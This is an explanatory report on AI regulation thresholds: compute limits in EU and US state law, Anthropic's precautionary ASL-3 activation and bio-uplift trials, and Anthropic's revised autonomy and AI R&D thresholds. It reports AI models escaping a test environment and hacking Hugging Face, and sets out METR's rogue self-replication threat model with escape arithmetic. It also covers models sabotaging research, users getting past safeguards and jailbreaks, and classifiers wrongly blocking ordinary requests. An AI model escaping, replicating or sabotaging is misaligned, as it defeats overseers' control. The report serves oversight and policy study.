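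DeepSeek-V3 is a rough check on the estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so at that rate, matching it in December 2024 should have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek used somewhat more than that, and its model was stronger than the original GPT-4 on common benchmarks.

More recent work makes any single halving time harder to defend. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements in training methods help more as training runs get larger. In his invented example, a new design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If real improvements behave this way, a developer working far below the threshold gains less from them than an average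 from the largest models suggests.

Other evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (November 2026) studied figures OpenAI published on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This does not yield a new halving time, because loss also falls when a company trains a bigger model. The eight-month halving time is best treated as an old estimate that may now be too long.

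By December 2026, efficient models had fallen below even the higher American threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, cited Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often "considerably less". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed on Twitter that the figure included training after the first stage. A reply to the post pointed out that McCandlish was describing most of the Claude models released in 2026, so Mythos and Fable could still be above 10²⁶.

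Under California's definition, a Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The state would still require a safety framework from Anthropic if the company had trained any model above the threshold, but it requires transparency reports only for new frontier models. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, though a less forthcoming company could choose not to.

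The thresholds miss some capable models and cover a growing number of ordinary ones. Training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. According to the Center for Data Innovation, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model past 10²⁶ in February 2025. The center cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ within months.

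A regulator cannot correct both errors by moving the threshold, because reducing one increases the other. Before California passed its law, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts, had found static thresholds both too narrow and too broad, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. The law firm's summary contrasts a small model that helps design malware, which should attract scrutiny, with a large one that only analyses business data.

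### Compute after pretraining and at the time of use

After pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, developers improve it with further training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so improvements in that range would make it equivalent to an unimproved model trained with between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold even at the low end.

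Improving a model after pretraining can take very little compute. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, and 14 percent in the largest case Heim and Koessler knew of. They recommended leaving fine-tuning out of the total, partly because many companies adapt the same model and would have to keep remeasuring it. But a recital of the EU AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California's law counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes.

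Counting these operations does not solve the problem, because a small number of them can greatly improve a model. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further, which took about 5 percent as much chip time as training V3 itself. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students, V3 scored 39 percent and R1 scored 80 percent. Adding 5 percent to V3's total leaves R1 at about a third of the EU threshold.

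R1 also performed better by writing out long chains of reasoning before it answered, which moves part of the computation from training to use. Producing each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 37 billion active parameters uses about 7.4 × 10¹³ operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 7.4 × 10¹⁵. If it makes 100 such attempts so that the user can keep the best one, it uses about 7.4 × 10¹⁷. A user can therefore spend 10,000 times as much compute on a question without adding to the training total.

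Another omission is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and so gets much of its ability cheaply. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them and adopted California's wording. This simplified compliance for companies that work in both states, but it also removed one of the few provisions that could have applied to a capable model that was cheap to train.

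### A first filter

Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that such thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She considered the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and rapidly changing, and doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would emerge at which scale. No deployed model had reached the American threshold when she wrote in July 2024, and she took this as a sign that policymakers were worrying about imagined future systems at the expense of auditing the harms of existing ones.

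Heim and Koessler agree with much of this. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and would not use it to decide what safeguards a model needs. But they think Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. In their scheme, regulators use a compute threshold as a first filter to pick which models to examine. The safeguards then depend on capability tests and risk assessments. A developer might have to take some precautions as soon as its model crosses the threshold, but should be able to drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary.

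Their best argument is that compute can be known in advance from the training plan, while capability tests require a trained model and user counts require one already in use. Cutting compute to avoid regulation would also usually make the model weaker. They think the measure is fair, too, because it tracks cost and so places the burden on developers who can afford it.

If crossing a threshold leads only to a notification and some tests, flagging a harmless model does little harm, and it makes sense to set the threshold low and accept many false alarms. By the same reasoning, the pause letter needed much stronger evidence, because it called for a halt to all training above GPT-4's level. The EU's threshold is lower than GPT-4's estimated compute but easier to defend, because the consequences of crossing it are much milder.

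The answer works less well for models that the filter misses. If a dangerous model stays under the threshold, regulators receive no notice to examine it, and the more accurate second-stage tests may never happen. Efficient training, distillation and heavy use of compute at inference make this more likely. In 2024 Heim and Koessler could reasonably say that the link between compute and capability would weaken gradually. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that two years later the link was already too weak for a threshold of 10²⁶ to identify the most capable models.

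They also acknowledge that it is not obvious which way a threshold should move. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, but a regulator might want to raise it after learning that models above it pose little risk, or to spare smaller companies that can cross it as chips get cheaper. "Effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better methods, would be a closer proxy for risk, but it is much harder to measure.

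A poorly set filter also does more harm as lawmakers attach heavier duties to it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. States are already going further, as the Illinois audits show. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards. If California applies those standards only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, it will be using a threshold meant for reporting to determine which developers must meet safety standards.

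Some gaps in these laws are unrelated to the compute threshold. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident triggered no duty under SB 53. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily and then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. A more accurate measure of capability would not have helped, because the missing rule concerned when a developer has to report.

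### How lawmakers can revise the thresholds

The EU has the most flexible arrangements on paper. The Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes. It would do so by a delegated act, a change to the details of a law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so it could deal with another model like DeepSeek-V3 without changing the threshold.

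A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This could spare companies whose models were expensive but mediocre. The Center for Data Innovation describes the procedure but gives no example of a developer that has used it.

Bertuzzi reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The rules became enforceable in August, and in October *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still gave the threshold as 10²⁵. The delay is defensible because companies plan training runs long in advance, and a threshold that moved every few months would make it hard to know which rules applied. But the Commission's power to revise the threshold is of little use if it leaves the number unchanged as models change.

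California gave its officials less power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state change the definitions by regulation, but a California Assembly committee analysis shows that by September 2025 the bill only let the Department of Technology advise the legislature each year. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the procedure is still untested. The department must also consider federal and international thresholds, which could push California towards whatever figure Congress adopts.

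State lawmakers have been more willing to add a second test than to change the compute threshold. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million so that the bill would not overburden start-ups. The final law raised it to $500 million, and New York later adopted the same figure. In California, companies that exceed only the compute threshold have lighter duties. This addresses Heim and Koessler's concern about small developers, but revenue does not measure how dangerous a model is, so a start-up with little income and a very capable model would escape the strictest rules.

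The history of 10²⁶ looks like anchoring. A 2023 order set it as a temporary figure, but it stayed in use despite the order's revocation and an expert report against static thresholds, and three state legislatures kept it. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for it. Still, legislators had a sensible reason to copy it, because companies can comply more easily with one definition than with four. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a larger dilemma, in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies while waiting may leave society exposed. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules. The California legislature's response to the January review will be a fairer test of anchoring than its decision to start with a familiar number.

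AI companies are now discussing a replacement. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Loss improves with better methods as well as more compute, so these limits would correct much of the drift. But Kaplan (2026) points out in Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ as much as V3 and R1 do.

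### After the thresholds were crossed

Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest example of an uneventful crossing. It used almost twice GPT-4's estimated training compute, and since July 2024 anyone has been able to download it and strip out its safeguards. No catastrophe has followed, and neither safeguards nor a short period of observation can easily explain why, so 10²⁵ FLOP was probably too low as an estimate of where severe danger begins. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ doesn't depend on that estimate, because it only identifies models to examine. Still, a company that paid to evaluate a harmless model can fairly count that as a cost of the threshold.

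The pause letter is harder to judge. The proposed six-month pause would have ended in September 2023, and no company released a clearly stronger model before then. Stronger models arrived in 2024 without disaster, so a halt at GPT-4 was not needed to prevent a catastrophe in the following year or two. This does not refute the signatories, because they had not forecast such a catastrophe. They had asked for safety protocols before the next step, arguing that nobody could say which step would be dangerous. By November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues were describing once-hypothetical risks, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws, as serious and documented. The pause might have given people time to prepare for these risks, but six months would have been a small part of the three years they had.

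People who remember only that famous people wanted to stop at GPT-4 may still see the letter as a failed prediction, as some critics did with other calls for strict rules. There is little evidence that this reaction affected legislation. Trump revoked the US executive order before any model on the market had crossed its threshold, so an uneventful crossing cannot have been the reason. California, New York and Illinois all passed their laws after models well beyond GPT-4 were common.

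The institute did not lose its audience either. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, a far stronger demand than a six-month pause, and has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the letter. People who sign already agree, so the count is little evidence of how sceptics responded. The prohibition would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Unlike the letter, the statement did not use an existing model as the limit.

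## Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold: safeguards switched on without proof of danger

Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons described the danger more directly than a training-compute threshold does, but it was harder to measure. When Claude Opus 4 was ready for release in May 2025, the company could not tell whether the model had reached the threshold, but it activated its stricter safeguards anyway.

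### The burden of proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect about a week before the release. Under it, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic focused on biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It measured a model's help against what people could achieve with tools available in 2023.

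That wording doesn't specify how much help is significant. Anthropic dealt with this by requiring proof of safety instead of proof of danger. It could keep its ordinary safeguards, ASL-2, only if it could show that a model was well below the threshold, and otherwise had to act as though the model had crossed it. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated "a substantial period" in which it could not show that models were close to the threshold but still could not rule out the risk.

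The stricter standard, ASL-3, covered misuse and theft. Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model, and that the company would find and fix any breach quickly. It also had to protect the model's weights from theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, and state hackers who were not singling the company out. Anthropic expected this protection to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

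### Test results that disagreed

Anthropic published its results in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Most of the tests were "rule-out" tests. A model that fails one is probably below the threshold, but a model that passes may not have crossed it. "Rule-in" tests, which can show that a model has crossed the threshold, are harder to run and typically need human participants.

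| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices planning an attack | Up to 2.8 times the score without AI: acceptable; 5 times or more: significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model alone | Below 50%: ruled out; above 80%: ruled in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as the previous model already was |
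| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte also questioned the model over three days. They thought it substantially raised the risk in some parts of the process, but it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

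The planning trial came closest to measuring uplift, the extra success people have with a model's help. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, while another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The internet group averaged 25 percent and the Opus 4 group averaged 63 percent. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

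A ratio of 2.53 is within the range that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was sensible with such small groups, since the ratio would have been about 2.9 if the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25. But the trial could hardly have produced the ratio of 5 that would have indicated significant added risk, because with the internet group at 25 percent, even perfect plans from the other group would have given a ratio of 4.

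Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that someone could try to make a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested "that this might be possible". TIME also reported that Anthropic was not certain the model posed a severe risk.

### A trial overtaken by new models

In a post about the next version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) called this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Karnofsky had foreseen this grey zone in 2024. Anthropic's models now passed most of its quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Finding out whether a model can help a beginner in a laboratory requires watching people try, which takes months. By the time the results arrive, the company has a stronger model.

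Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence. It did not name the trial, but it was probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, helped fund the study, and the paper thanks four Anthropic employees for their help.

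The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the researchers kept them separate and simplified some. A random half had only the internet, while the others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

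The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI having any effect from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had designed the trial expecting about 40 percent of the group with AI and 19 percent of the group without it to succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

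Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 69 percent completed the cell-growing task, against 55 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

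Even the top of that interval is below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's figure was for uplift on the whole path to a weapon, and small gains at each step could multiply. Three steps at 1.42 each would give 2.9. The trial shows little sign of this, though, since the same analysis estimated the gain on the three core tasks together at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

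The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner might not notice. Part of the problem was also how people used the models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers counted four new frontier models launched during the trial.

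Some of the delay is avoidable. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but much of that went into working out how to run it. The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using them to check the quick tests that companies run at every release. This would work only where a company can still tighten the safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has let people download the weights.

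Anthropic could fairly call the trial ambiguous about its newest model, but the trial did reduce disagreement about the models of mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates somewhat.

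### Better at the computer than at the bench

Another trial from the same period found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, and each normally did one coding task, either with or without AI.

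The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). With AI, they also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted without it, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices they were helping. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

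This trial also had weaknesses, since some participants had experience in writing prompts and a few found questions from two of the public tests online. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two trials, because the bottom of one interval, 2.63, is just above the top of the other, 2.62. The results more likely differ because the trials measured different things. AI helped novices a great deal with finding and applying knowledge, and much less with work they had to do by hand.

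The computer trial is alarming if what stops attackers is a lack of knowledge, but the laboratory trial is fairly reassuring if the obstacle is practical skill. Anthropic had admitted in the system card that it did not know which obstacle mattered more. The experts it surveyed generally agreed that hands-on skill was important, but some thought people might be overstating it as a barrier. Better tests of the model alone would not have settled this, because the question is as much about biology and attackers as about AI.

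### OpenAI's precautionary "High"

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and run code on a user's behalf. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and was taking a precautionary approach.

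It argued that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that although each recent improvement looked minor by itself, enough of them could carry a model across. A fixed threshold can catch this kind of gradual drift.

OpenAI's threshold refers to novices, but its evidence suggested that the agent would most benefit people with more training. Seven outside experts, who each tested the agent for three to five hours, thought it could significantly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The two 2026 trials tested only novices, so they don't show how much AI would help a trained biologist with bad intentions. The organiser writing for METR thinks trials with expert teams are essential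 but expects them to be substantially harder to run.

Fortune's headline, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid…* (Nolan, 2025), left out OpenAI's caution and presented help with bioweapons as something the agent could do. Newspapers had similarly reported OpenAI's guarded statement about GPT-2 as a firm conclusion.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it repeated the precautionary wording almost exactly, and in August 2026 it was still treating new models as High in biology. This once exceptional classification had become routine, which may well be right, since later models are generally more capable. But outsiders can now learn little from a "High" label about whether a release is more dangerous than the last.

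### The safeguards and their cost

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's main defence, a set of classifiers that screen users' requests and Claude's answers in real time. To train them, Anthropic sorted uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, permissible but related to the danger, and clearly harmless. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and taught the classifiers to tell them apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

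Anthropic designed the safeguards mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. Making a biological weapon involves many difficult steps, so an attacker would need help repeatedly, and a trick that works for one question is not much use. The company offered rewards to anyone who reported a universal jailbreak. When it learns of a new one, it can have a language model write many variations of the attack and train a classifier to block them. It aimed to do this within days or weeks. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions from the safeguards.

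Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. A large model's weights take a long time to copy under such a limit, which gives the company a chance to notice and stop the transfer.

The main drawback for users is that classifiers sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic called such errors inevitable and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but its activation report gave no rate. In January 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that an earlier version led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic said it had reduced wrongful blocking significantly before launch. An average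 rate also obscures differences between users, since a biologist will run into the classifiers far more often than a novelist.

An uneventful period after the release cannot show whether these safeguards were necessary, because Anthropic introduced them with the model. The laboratory trial is better evidence about the danger, because its participants used models without the classifiers. It suggests Opus 4 was probably below the threshold, although determined attackers might learn to use a model better than the volunteers did, and would not have to stop after eight weeks.

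If so, the activation was a false alarm, but Anthropic has said that it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. Because a missed danger could lead to a pandemic, even a small chance that the model had crossed the threshold justified that cost.

### What the activation achieved

Anthropic had hoped that reaching an important capability level would also give it the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it conceded that this had mostly not happened. A company unsure whether its own model is dangerous has, in Anthropic's words, "a weak external case" for asking others to act.

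Besides the grey zone, Anthropic blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and economic growth over safety. It credits policies like its own with informing the transparency rules in California, New York and the EU, but a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a duty to adopt the safeguards. By comparison, banks and officials reacted to the Claude Mythos warning within days in April 2026. Anthropic could show them flaws in real software, but no company could responsibly offer a comparable demonstration for a biological weapon.

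Other critics thought Anthropic was breaking its promises. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, wrote that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next tier, by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out, the policy described the capabilities that would call for ASL-4, but not the safeguards or detailed warning tests it had promised. Anthropic told Lovely that the 2023 version of the policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024.

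A reader of Lovely's post asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it was only treating the model as though it needed ASL-3. The question is fair. The grey zone can weaken a commitment because it lets a company take credit for caution while leaving open whether the event that triggers its other promises has occurred. Another commenter complained that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements about a week before the release. The version then in force did not cover the risk from employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights.

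OpenAI's commitments were even harder to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had not said whether its High security controls were in place, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that they were.

Defenders of the two decisions care more about what the companies did than about whom they persuaded. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. The trial organiser writing for METR argues that classifiers probably take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger will have none ready when the proof arrives. Using them early also gives the company time to reduce the number of harmless requests they block.

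Anthropic's preparations support this argument. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to need only ASL-2, but it had improved somewhat on the biology tests. After that launch, Anthropic decided to have stronger protections ready for its next top model whether or not the model needed them. The company says it developed its increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. It might have built something like them anyway, and it has an interest in crediting its own policy. But its engineers knew from the written standard what to build before anyone could prove that the danger was real, which is the best evidence in this case for setting a threshold early.

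Anthropic could act on suspicion because the ASL-3 safeguards were practical to implement. At higher levels, the same rule could have required it to defend its models against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report cited by Anthropic calls "currently not possible". If a model's danger was uncertain, the company would then have had to either meet a standard it could not reach alone or stop. This problem contributed to its decision to rewrite the policy in 2026.

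## Thresholds for AI autonomy and automated AI research: lines redefined as they came near

Anthropic barely changed the wording of its threshold for ordinary biological weapons from 2025 to 2026, but between October 2024 and July 2026 it revised five times its thresholds for models that act on their own or speed up AI research and development (R&D). In November 2026, it announced that it had met the latest version.

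| In force from | Threshold | What reaching it would trigger |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "Autonomous replication and adaptation" | ASL-3 safeguards |
| October 2024 | Replication becomes a "checkpoint"; a new threshold covers models that can "significantly advance AI development" | At the checkpoint, more tests and faster preparation; at the new threshold, stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | AI R&D-4: "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic"; AI R&D-5: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | At AI R&D-4, a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level; at AI R&D-5, safeguards stricter than ASL-3 |
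| February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Security, monitoring and alignment work that Anthropic plans to do |
| April 2026 | The same, with a note that "progress" means AI capabilities overall and not researchers' productivity | The same plans |
| July 2026 | Twice the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of AI, or models able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers | The same plans |

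A company may redefine a threshold because it misjudged the danger, because its tests stopped working, or because it no longer wants to do what crossing the threshold would require. Anthropic's revisions do not all have the same explanation.

### A model that copies itself

METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, as it recalls in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). The term means a model's ability to obtain money and computers, run copies of itself on them and deal with obstacles without human help. Anthropic used this capability as one of its first triggers for ASL-3.

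For Claude 3, released in 2024, Anthropic set the threshold at passing at least half of a set of tasks, and succeeding in at least 10% of attempts at a task counted as a pass. With ten tasks and ten attempts at each, five successes out of 100 could be enough.

*Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, objected that this boundary was hard to relate to the risk to society. Suppose an escape requires five of these steps in a row, and the model succeeds at each one time in ten. If any failure exposes it, its chance of escaping is 1 in 100,000. If it can try each step 50 times unnoticed, its chance is about 97 percent. A model with the same test score could have either chance of escaping, and neither figure indicates whether an escaped model would cause what Anthropic (2023) called a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths.

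In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had come to believe that the capabilities it first considered did not call for ASL-3.

The change was convenient for Anthropic, which did not have ASL-3 safeguards in place until May 2025. But METR, which had no model to sell, moved in a similar direction a month after Anthropic did. METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of rogue copies, yet it gave low priority to a separate threshold for them, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. It preferred to test for general autonomy. It is therefore more likely that Anthropic made the change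 because it had misjudged the level of capability that mattered.

Neither organisation had concluded that self-replication was harmless. In November 2025, METR still assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a catastrophic risk through rogue replication, and judged this unlikely.

In the same revision, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance. It argued that such tests could miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a sixfold safety buffer between its models and the threshold, because nobody could say with confidence how large the buffer should be. It replaced both with the burden of proof that later led to the ASL-3 decision on biological weapons.

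### From one junior researcher to all of them

The new concern in October 2024 was that AI could speed up AI research so much that companies could no longer assess the risks in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold for this concern into the two levels in the table. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic mainly feared that a model doing research inside the company could sabotage it.

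The word "fully" made the AI R&D-4 threshold hard to meet. Suppose a model can now do, almost instantly, the tasks that take up 90 percent of a junior researcher's week. The researcher could do ten times as much work, but the model would not have met the threshold, because a person still has to do the other 10 percent.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped AI R&D-4 and kept one threshold, which Anthropic had previously used to define AI R&D-5. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, note that the promised case for safety went with it. The new policy only recommended that the whole industry make a "strong argument" at this point. (In the same rewrite Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause.)

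Anthropic kept the underlying threat model. It created a separate category for sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings and promised to report on that risk regularly. But it removed a threshold that its models were approaching and that could have required burdensome action. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself argued the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, which comes close to admitting that the threshold had become inconvenient.

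The evidence was also getting harder to interpret. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it found the report's evidence inadequate and based its own view partly on tests done after the model's release. METR thought the report's survey of how people used the model revealed little because of its sample size and questions. It also found that the report left out how much AI might accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

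### What "twice as fast" means

The February wording left it unclear what had to double. In April, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic settled on the pace of AI progress as a whole. The difference is large, as an example from version 3.4 shows. In a normal year a company might use three times as much training compute as the year before, and use it three times as efficiently. Its "effective" compute would then grow 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one:

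9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in one year.

If the company's computing power still grows only threefold, the remaining factor of 27 has to come from better methods, which is equal to three normal years of improvement (3³ = 27).

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) of METR extends this reasoning to the researchers and estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four- to ninefold. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

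Under the other reading, a doubling of researchers' productivity would have been enough, and Anthropic might have passed that by the summer. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic said its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before 2025. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated in July that such an increase implied that researchers' effective output had more than doubled. The calculation assumed that the code was as good as before, and others at METR disagreed with it.

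The April change still looks like a genuine clarification, because "two years of AI progress" most naturally refers to the progress itself, and AI R&D-5 had already referred to the rate of scaling.

In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold again, so that AI doubling the pace of progress no longer counts if progress is no faster than before. Suppose a company's effective compute would grow threefold this year without AI tools, but grows ninefold with them, the same as last year. AI has doubled the pace, because 3² = 9, but the company has not met the threshold. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend was not strong evidence of it. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

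That reasoning fits the danger of runaway progress, but it leaves out the risk of models having a lot of influence over their successors. Models have that influence at any company whose progress depends on AI to that extent, whether or not overall progress is accelerating. Anthropic's separate sabotage category covers some of this risk.

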